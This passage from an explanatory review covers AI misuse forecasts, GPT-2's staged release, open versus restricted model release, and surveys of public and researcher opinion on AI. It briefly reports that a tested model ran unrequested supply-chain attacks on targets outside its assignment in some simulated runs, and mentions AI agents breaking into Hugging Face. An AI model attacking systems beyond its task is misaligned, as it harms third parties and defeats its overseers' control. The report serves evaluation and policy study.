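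The report covered technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so its forecasting period ended in early 2023. Its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI when they wrote it. Their concern about copied voices had proved justified by 2019. They also expected developers and regulators to increasingly restrict access to powerful systems, as companies have since done.

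Several other capabilities the report anticipated had arrived by 2026, though this does not show that they were widely misused. Project Glasswing has demonstrated automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This supports the report's concern about automated persuasion, but does not show how often propagandists use it or whether it changes elections.

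The physical predictions are harder to judge because armed groups were already using drones without AI in 2017. Later drone attacks support the predictions only if autonomy made them easier or more damaging. The report's main concern about faked video was politicians, although it noted that the technique had first spread through pornography. Lawmakers have since acted on that use too. The European Union will ban AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

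The report also left out unintended harm, so it would not have covered the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Most of its predictions described broad tendencies without giving probabilities, which makes them easier to confirm than to refute.

### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

Brundage and Jack Clark, another of the report's authors, were working at OpenAI by the time it published its study of the GPT-2 release. The company had announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so it released four versions in stages, from smallest to largest. It called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure"; "responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security.

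*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the releases and the research done between them. The table shows each version's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also gives the result of a Cornell University experiment in which people judged the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had continued from a real opening.

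| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of selected stories |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | About 66% |
| August | 774 million | About 75% |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75% |

Real articles from *The New York Times* scored about the same as stories from the two largest models. But the researchers had picked the three or four most readable of every 20 generated stories. They later repeated the study without selecting stories by hand, and again found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355 million and 774 million parameter versions. Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away.

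OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misuse, but most showed little technical skill, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse, but it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing privately. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology.

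Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed or quoted machine learning researchers who criticised the delay. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, because researchers need access to study and prevent misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also rebuilt the model, but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

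The University of Washington team that built Grover, a fake-news generator, argued that a generator is the best tool for detecting its own output, which would mean that defenders need the full model. Solaiman and colleagues found evidence against this claim. Their best detector, built on RoBERTa, a different model that does not generate text, recognised text from the largest GPT-2 about 95 per cent of the time. It was more accurate than detectors of similar size built on GPT-2. Defenders could therefore get at least some of what they needed from the sample outputs OpenAI published in May, without the largest model. However, attackers can use a published detector to practise avoiding detection.

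The lack of visible misuse does not show that the delay worked. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to attackers, or the most capable attackers may have hidden their use of it. The students' copy was also public before OpenAI released its largest model, which makes it less likely that the last months of delay prevented much.

The GPT-2 case is better evidence about procedure. It showed that a company could give outside researchers early access under a legal agreement, though only after long negotiations. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose who gets such access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they shared unflattering results. Staged release also needs good security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service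 before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

OpenAI's decision concerned a single model, but in 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, required everyone who submitted a paper to discuss the broader effects of their work on society. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) pointed out that such statements were familiar in other fields but new to NeurIPS. GovAI helped researchers write them with *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, by Carolyn Ashurst, Anderljung, Dafoe and four others. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), a later study of the impact statements, cites the guide.

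Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), several of whom had helped write the guide, then assessed the requirement in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They compared it with the impact sections of grant applications and with institutional review boards, the committees that assess the ethics of research. They thought the episode was most useful as a lesson in how a research community governs itself.

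NeurIPS authors write their impact statements after finishing the research, whereas review boards and funders usually consider a project before it starts, when they can still change it. Authors also want their papers accepted, which gives them a reason to play down the risks. Writing a statement can encourage researchers to think about misuse, but a paper that describes a serious risk can still appear in full. The requirement is therefore weak evidence on whether restricting publication makes people safer.

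### The case for open release

The best argument for open release is about power as well as scientific progress. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. If one company controls a model, it can decide who uses it, what they pay and which of its faults outsiders can study, so everyone else has to trust the company's account of the risks.

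Open release lets independent researchers check that account. Bostrom thought developers could deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because abilities are easier to test objectively. Outsiders might also care more about safety and less about the company's success. Open release also lets other people adapt a model to needs its developer has neglected, such as languages with few written texts. GPT-2's early users built tools for writing code and correcting grammar.

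Secrecy may also do little to stop the most dangerous attackers. A government may be able to train or steal a model, while a small organisation trying to defend itself can do neither. If the strongest attackers will get the model anyway, withholding it mainly disadvantages defenders. The public evidence from GPT-2 supports the critics on this point, because copies spread and the abuse OpenAI feared did not visibly follow.

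But that evidence comes from a weak model, and the case for openness becomes less convincing as models gain dangerous abilities. Unlike a hosted service, which a company can withdraw, weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. The Middlebury experiment also showed that people with the weights can retrain a model for purposes its developer would reject. The case for openness is strongest when a model adds little to what attackers can already do, or when defenders can quickly use it.

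### Restricted cyber models in 2026

Companies now use the central-access approach for some of their most capable models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in September 2026 and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

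Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). If OpenAI published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model without those safeguards.

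Restrictions gain time only until someone releases an open model with similar abilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's general index of model performance in September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model in the comparison it cited (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026). These scores do not show how long the restrictions on Astra will matter, because the index measures more than cyber ability and a gap in points cannot be converted into months.

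By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, defenders should benefit most from extra time in software security, because patches are often quick to write and easy to distribute. Giving defenders early access to a cyber model resembles the practice of warning a software maker before publishing a flaw. But the delay helps only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, and in Project Glasswing repairs lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. Organisations outside the group of testers cannot use the restricted model to look for flaws in their own systems.

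## Survey evidence: what Americans thought about AI in 2018

Voters had little say in how companies released GPT-2 and Astra. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe expected the public to gain influence over AI, because public opinion had already shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change. Their report *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes what 2,000 American adults thought of the technology, the problems it might cause and the institutions that might manage it.

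### How the survey worked

The polling company YouGov ran the survey online from 6 to 14 June 2018. It used the government's 2016 American Community Survey to draw a target sample representing American adults, then looked in its own panel for people who resembled that sample in gender, age, race and education. It interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000.

The 2,000 respondents still differed somewhat from the population, so YouGov weighted their answers. For example, if a group makes up 10 per cent of the population but only 5 per cent of a sample, each member's answer counts about twice. The weights also accounted for region and how people had voted in 2016.

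Zhang and Dafoe calculated a margin of error for each estimate, at the 95 per cent confidence level, rather than one for the whole survey. In a simple random sample of 2,000, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. Many questions went to only about 650 people, which raises the margin to about 4 points. Only 195 respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering, so results for them could be off by 7 points. Weighting usually makes the true margins a little wider.

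Zhang and Dafoe registered their planned analysis in advance, which made it harder to try many comparisons and report only the striking ones. The Center for the Governance of AI later published the data and code, so other researchers can rerun the analysis.

### Support for developing AI

Before asking for opinions, Zhang and Dafoe defined AI as computer systems that do things "that usually require human intelligence". They also showed each respondent five current uses, chosen at random from a list of 14 that included translating languages, blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. Forty-one per cent of respondents supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Another 28 per cent did neither, and 10 per cent did not know.

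Support for AI was higher among people with higher incomes, more education or computing experience, and among men. It was 59 per cent in households earning over $100,000 a year and 33 per cent in those earning under $30,000. Among college graduates, 57 per cent supported AI, compared with 29 per cent of people who had not studied beyond high school. Support was 58 per cent among people with computing experience and 31 per cent among those without it, and 47 per cent among men and 35 per cent among women.

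These differences remained after Zhang and Dafoe adjusted for the other characteristics they measured. The researchers suggested that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic about AI. This is plausible, but they did not ask respondents about the risk to their own jobs.

A much larger majority, 82 per cent, agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", and only 6 per cent disagreed. In a 2017 European Union survey with the same question, 88 per cent agreed. But someone who wants strict licensing and someone who trusts companies to test their own products could both agree, because the question leaves open who should manage AI and what trade-offs are acceptable.

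### Thirteen problems for governments and companies

Zhang and Dafoe described 13 governance challenges and showed each respondent five of them. Respondents estimated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within 10 years, first in the United States and then worldwide. They also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table gives the average answers.

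| Challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Unemployment from automation | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
| Alignment with human values | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
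| Disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| US-China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| Failure of critical systems | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

The four challenges that people thought most likely were all prominent in the news at the time. The highest and lowest importance ratings among the 13 challenges were only 0.15 points apart. Ratings differed far more by age, with about 85 per cent of respondents aged 73 and over calling each challenge very important, compared with 40 per cent of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated every challenge less important than other people did.

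Some of the descriptions make the ratings hard to interpret. The description for critical systems mentioned accidents that could kill at least 10 per cent of humanity, yet respondents rated that challenge least important. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that respondents had given lower ratings to dangers they thought unlikely. Respondents may also have skimmed the long descriptions.

Two descriptions combined a problem with a remedy. One included a ban on autonomous weapons, and the other included a guaranteed standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation. A respondent who feared autonomous weapons but opposed a ban had no clear way to answer. The printed description of AI in sentencing and parole refers to "hiring decisions", a phrase apparently copied from the description about recruitment.

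### Whom people trusted

Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest, and to manage its development and use. Each respondent rated five organisations on each question. The table combines the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount" for some of the organisations. A dash means Zhang and Dafoe did not ask.

| Organisation | To develop AI | To manage AI |
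|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| Tech companies in general | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| International research bodies such as CERN | 41% | 37% |
| Non-profits such as OpenAI | 40% | – |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group | – | 39% |
| US civilian or federal government | 30% | 27% |
| United Nations | – | 29% |
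| Facebook | 19% | 21% |

Respondents had more confidence in companies to manage AI than in the federal government, which would have to pass and enforce any national law. Zhang and Dafoe give the figures as 41 and 26 per cent in their main text, slightly below the totals from their appendix. OpenAI was still a non-profit at the time, so its result is weak evidence of trust in the later company.

Facebook's chief executive had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal two months before the survey, which may have contributed to the company's low score. But Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017.

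### High-level machine intelligence

Respondents also gave their views on high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all tasks "economically relevant today" better than the median human. Thirty-one per cent supported its development and 27 per cent opposed it.

More respondents expected advanced AI to be bad for humanity in the long run (34 per cent) than good (about 27 per cent). The first group includes the 12 per cent of respondents who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 21 per cent expected the effect to be more or less neutral, and 18 per cent did not know. Only 25 per cent of women supported developing advanced AI, compared with 39 per cent of men, although some writers had argued that it was mainly men who worried about it.

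The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that by 2028 machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, rising to 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had forecast much later dates, though their survey defined the milestone more strictly.

Other answers suggest that the percentages were not careful forecasts. At the start of the survey, respondents estimated the chance of global disasters within 10 years, each of which would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Their average answers imply that about 8 of the 15 disasters on the list would happen. Zhang and Dafoe thought people might have favoured the middle option, 40 to 60 per cent. The question about high-level machine intelligence had the same ranges, so the same habit could have contributed to the 54 per cent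 figure.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. On average, respondents put the chance that AI would cause one of those global disasters within 10 years at 45 per cent, among the lowest figures on the list. If only high-level machine intelligence could do so much damage, dividing 45 per cent by the 54 per cent chance that it would be developed by then gives a risk of more than 80 per cent once it exists. Yet only about a third of respondents expected its overall effect to be bad. They probably answered each question separately, without working out how their answers fit together.

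### Messages about a race with China

Zhang and Dafoe built several experiments into the survey by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. In the most elaborate one, everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, according to leading analysts. Three of the four groups then read another message.

All respondents then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

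| Group | Further message | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | America must stay ahead; a leaked official memo says China is on a path to win | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war | The race could cause catastrophic accidents; Elon Musk warns of a third world war | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | The same warning about accidents; Stephen Hawking describes AI's dangers and its potential for good | 49.7% | 51.2% |

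Only the message about the risk of war had a detectable effect, reducing support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe described this as a fall of 27 per cent, which matches the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent.

Even this modest effect needs replication. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, and with six comparisons, at least one has a fair chance of looking significant by luck. The common humanity group read the same warning about accidents but did not respond in the same way. The experiment also cannot show whether talk of a race is harmful, as critics of race framing fear, because the control group also read about an arms race.

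The survey found support for both investment and cooperation, and many respondents did not see the two as alternatives. The correlation between responses to the two statements was only −0.05.

In a separate experiment, half the respondents rated American AI research and the other half rated Chinese research. About 46 per cent called American research above average or the best in the world, while 53 per cent said the same of Chinese research. Zhang and Dafoe considered the two countries the clear world leaders, so they concluded that the public underestimated both. They warned that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tension between the two governments.

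### Low knowledge and opinions formed on the spot

Another experiment tested what people thought the technical terms meant. Zhang and Dafoe showed each of four groups a different term, "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", without defining it, and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

In the group that saw the term "artificial intelligence", 63 per cent thought that virtual assistants used it and 56 per cent thought that driverless cars did. Only 36 per cent said the same of Google Search, 29 per cent of Google Translate, and 28 per cent of film or book recommendations. Answers varied with the term shown for nine of the ten technologies. For example, 52 per cent thought that Google Search used automation, compared with the 36 per cent who thought it used artificial intelligence.

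This is evidence of low knowledge and, in part, of low attention. In the "robotics" group, only 68 per cent chose industrial robots, even though the answer is in the name. People who spent an unusually short or long time on the survey tended to choose fewer items. Some people may also stop thinking of a product as AI once they use it every day.

People who know little about a subject can still have real preferences about it, but they may form an opinion only when asked. Two other experiments, in which changing the question made little difference to the answers, are consistent with this. Between 81 and 85 per cent agreed that the technology needs careful management, whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both. Between 21 and 27 per cent agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, with no significant difference between time frames of 10, 20 and 50 years.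 Zhang and Dafoe found this second result puzzling, since machines should be able to do more jobs as time passes. Respondents may have expected institutions to adapt, or they may have paid little attention to the time frame.

Question wording matters more when opinions are weak. Zhang and Dafoe cited a 2017 poll in which 51 per cent supported further AI research and 31 per cent opposed it. In another poll, published in 2018, 77 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on work and life and 23 per cent a negative one, which leaves no room for neutral answers. In Zhang and Dafoe's own survey, 28 per cent were neutral. The survey's list of mostly helpful uses of AI may have raised support, although they did not test this.

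YouGov could correct for differences in age or education in its online panel, but people who join such a panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. If so, the survey overstated support for AI. Zhang and Dafoe called their results "more suggestive than conclusive".

### What the results implied for policy

Companies, governments and other groups had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, and some of those principles conflict. For example, making a prediction as accurate as possible can conflict with treating different groups equally. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for a 2020 conference, Zhang and Dafoe wrote that they expected such conflicts to become political disputes as institutions tried to apply the principles.

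Zhang and Dafoe cited Zhang's 2019 report for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on divisions among voters. Americans disagreed, partly along party lines, about how to regulate facial recognition and the algorithms that select social media posts. Democrats were much more opposed than Republicans to police use of facial recognition, and several strongly Democratic states and cities had adopted or proposed moratoriums on it. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that policymakers needed to recognise these differences for public debate to be productive.

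The implications of low trust in government are less clear. Zhang and Dafoe described one study in which people who distrusted others generally wanted more regulation, even when they thought the government was corrupt. In a later study, people preferred regulation if they trusted the government more than large companies. Americans in 2018 trusted technology companies more than the government, so the second study would suggest weak demand for government rules on AI.

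Zhang and Dafoe also found that trust in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI. In research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, by contrast, people who trust the institutions involved are usually more accepting of the technology. But the analysis was not part of their registered plan, and they called it exploratory. They asked respondents to accept a trade-off or choose between policies only in the questions about China, so their results don't show which laws the public would prefer.

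### Public opinion since 2018

Later surveys show more concern, but few can be compared directly with the 2018 figures. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from around the world, found that people were increasingly aware of AI but, unlike AI researchers, tended to think of it as human-like.

The clearest evidence of a recent change comes from a question that Quinnipiac University repeated. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 38 per cent expected more good than harm (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent expected more good (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share without an opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent.

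Zhang and Dafoe's figure of 34 per cent does not belong in this series, because their respondents were judging the long-run effect of machines that did not yet exist. The pattern by income is easier to compare. In the 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 60 per cent of people in households earning over $200,000 expected more good than harm, while 59 per cent of those in households earning under $50,000 expected more harm. Richer people were also more favourable in 2018, though the questions and income bands differed.

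Other surveys cover subjects that Zhang and Dafoe did not. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that about half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively. Pew's question about how AI in daily life makes people feel was worded differently in 2021. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) again found mixed views of AI's implications.

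The political division may be smaller than Zhang's earlier work suggested, at least on the general question of whether to regulate. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults found that two in three thought the government had done too little about AI. Democrats, independents and Republicans gave similar answers. This is stronger evidence that people want government action than the 2018 finding that 82 per cent wanted AI to be carefully managed, because Annenberg's question was specifically about the government. The parties could still disagree about particular rules, as they did over facial recognition.

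GovAI returned to the subject in January 2025 with *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), which brought together academic studies and polls, mainly from Britain and the United States, and introduced AI SHARE, a database of survey evidence. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found in a related commentary, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, that people in both countries were more concerned than optimistic overall, but noted a lack of data tracking opinion over time.

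The question about careful management is one of the few with a longer history. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a later GovAI article on the growing consensus that AI needs such management. But 82 per cent of Americans already agreed in 2018, which leaves little room to measure rising concern. Repeating the 2018 question about support for developing AI, with the same definition and list of uses, would better show how far opinion has moved.

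## Surveys of AI researchers: forecasts and views on governance

Dafoe and Zhang helped survey machine learning researchers two years before they surveyed the American public. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, was then also at FHI, as were Dafoe and Owain Evans. The paper was published in a journal in 2018.

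The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21 per cent) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, to avoid drawing more replies from people with strong views about it. Non-respondents had more citations on average (about 4,500, compared with 2,700 for respondents) and more years in the field. These differences probably did little to distort the forecast dates, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected advanced AI.

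### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both versions measure the same belief, but people who gave years put the event about 30 per cent sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for region and other characteristics. They had no good reason to prefer either version, so they averaged the two.

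They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. They then averaged the n curves at every future year t:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. If one researcher gives a 90 per cent chance within 30 years and another gives 10 per cent, their joint forecast averages to 50 per cent, although neither of them holds that view.

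Most of the 352 researchers answered a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, by 2061. Forecasts differed widely by region, with 50 per cent reached after 30 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America.

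Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgment. These choices matter most for distant events. If someone gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening within 50 years, analysts have to use the fitted curve to estimate the year by which that person would give it a 50 per cent chance.

### Every task by 2061, every occupation by 2138

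A randomly chosen group instead forecast when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of this within 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for all tasks.

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task before they could do every job, which makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. Yet respondents from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but to take 109 years to be able to do the job of AI researcher, one of the occupations on the survey's list.

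Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because the definition used for the occupations forecast, which AI Impacts kept in later surveys, covers only whether such machines "could be built". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless describes the forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or may have pictured a whole job as more than the tasks that make it up. Either way, they seem to have had no settled date in mind, and a planner who quotes 2061 instead of 2138 is choosing between two wordings of the question.

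### Good and bad outcomes

Respondents also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median probabilities were 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The medians do not add up to 100 because each was calculated separately.

Most researchers doubted that progress would become explosive. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence.

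The survey also presented respondents with an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63 per cent considered work on it less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. Only about 8 per cent considered it more valuable.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

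Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Respondents gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. The table compares some of these forecasts with later events.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, though not in that tournament |
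| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still far slower in 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | No robot had shown this by 2024 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Language models could do this by 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
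| Routinely prove publishable theorems without help | 2059 | Probably decades early, but not fully verified |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later study of machine learning researchers' predictions, cites the poker and Atari results. The poker forecast was about right. In the other examples, the researchers' predicted dates were too late for software and too early for robots.

The forecast for mathematics looks like the largest error. In 2016, researchers expected an even chance of reaching the milestone within 43 years. By 2023, researchers answering the same question expected an even chance within 22 years, as VentureBeat reported. Even the 22-year forecast now looks too long. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company warned that results without such proofs could contain errors,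 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The milestone also requires the machine to choose its own theorems, so outside mathematicians still have to judge whether the model meets it.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time. In 2016, they estimated that AI was 33 years away from writing a bestselling novel.

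These cases alone do not show how accurate the survey was. Each date marked only an even chance that a milestone would be reached by then, so one early or late result proves little. A fair test would judge all 32 milestones by their full descriptions, which can be strict. In the Python task, for instance, a system was supposed to receive only a specification and some examples, but language models had seen many sorting programs in training. The milestones are also not independent, because one advance in language models resolved several of them at once.

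Dafoe warned in the 2018 agenda that such forecasts are not especially reliable. Grace and colleagues cited research in which political experts' predictions were less accurate than simple extrapolation. They hoped AI would be easier to predict, because progress in many technologies is regular over long periods and the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's. But averaging removes only errors that differ between people, so if most researchers underestimate language models, the average forecast will too.

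### The later waves

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. Each date below is the one by which respondents gave the event an even chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
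|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year earlier than most accounts. It also reports that the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years passed between the two forecasts, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. That shift is still much smaller than the gap in forecasts between asking about tasks and asking about occupations, which the researchers could not fully explain even in the latest survey.

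Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave researchers a good reason to change their minds. AI Impacts also began to invite authors from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change could reflect who answered. All three revisions brought the date closer. Three are too few to establish that the forecasts lag behind the evidence, but more revisions in the same direction would suggest it, because someone who uses all the available information should be as likely to move a date later as earlier.

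The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they don't reflect the systems of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It excluded some of these because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues the sample came from.

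The most quoted result is the researchers' estimate of the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18 per cent. The 5 per cent figure from 2016 is not comparable, because that question covered extremely bad outcomes in general and assumed that high-level machine intelligence already existed.

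Wording affects these answers less than it affects the forecast dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports similar medians for four versions of the question. But researchers disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in 2024 a quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more. There is also no record of past extinctions against which to check the median.

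AI researchers' concern about extreme risk does not translate into agreement on policy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with concern about extreme risk, because someone may take a 10 per cent risk seriously and still worry more about what AI is doing now.

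### Whom researchers trusted, and what they wanted

Surveys are more reliable when they ask researchers what they want than when they ask for forecasts. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers' views from September and October 2019. The team contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, including some from the 2016 survey, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and 91 per cent were men. The team did not release individual answers, to protect respondents' privacy, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis as they can for the public survey.

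Respondents rated how much they trusted different organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, with scores above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, and OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies. Facebook scored lowest among the American companies, as it had with the public.

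Researchers and the public disagreed most about the military and international bodies. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. The two surveys worded the question differently and many of the researchers were not American, so the direction of these differences is more meaningful than their exact size.

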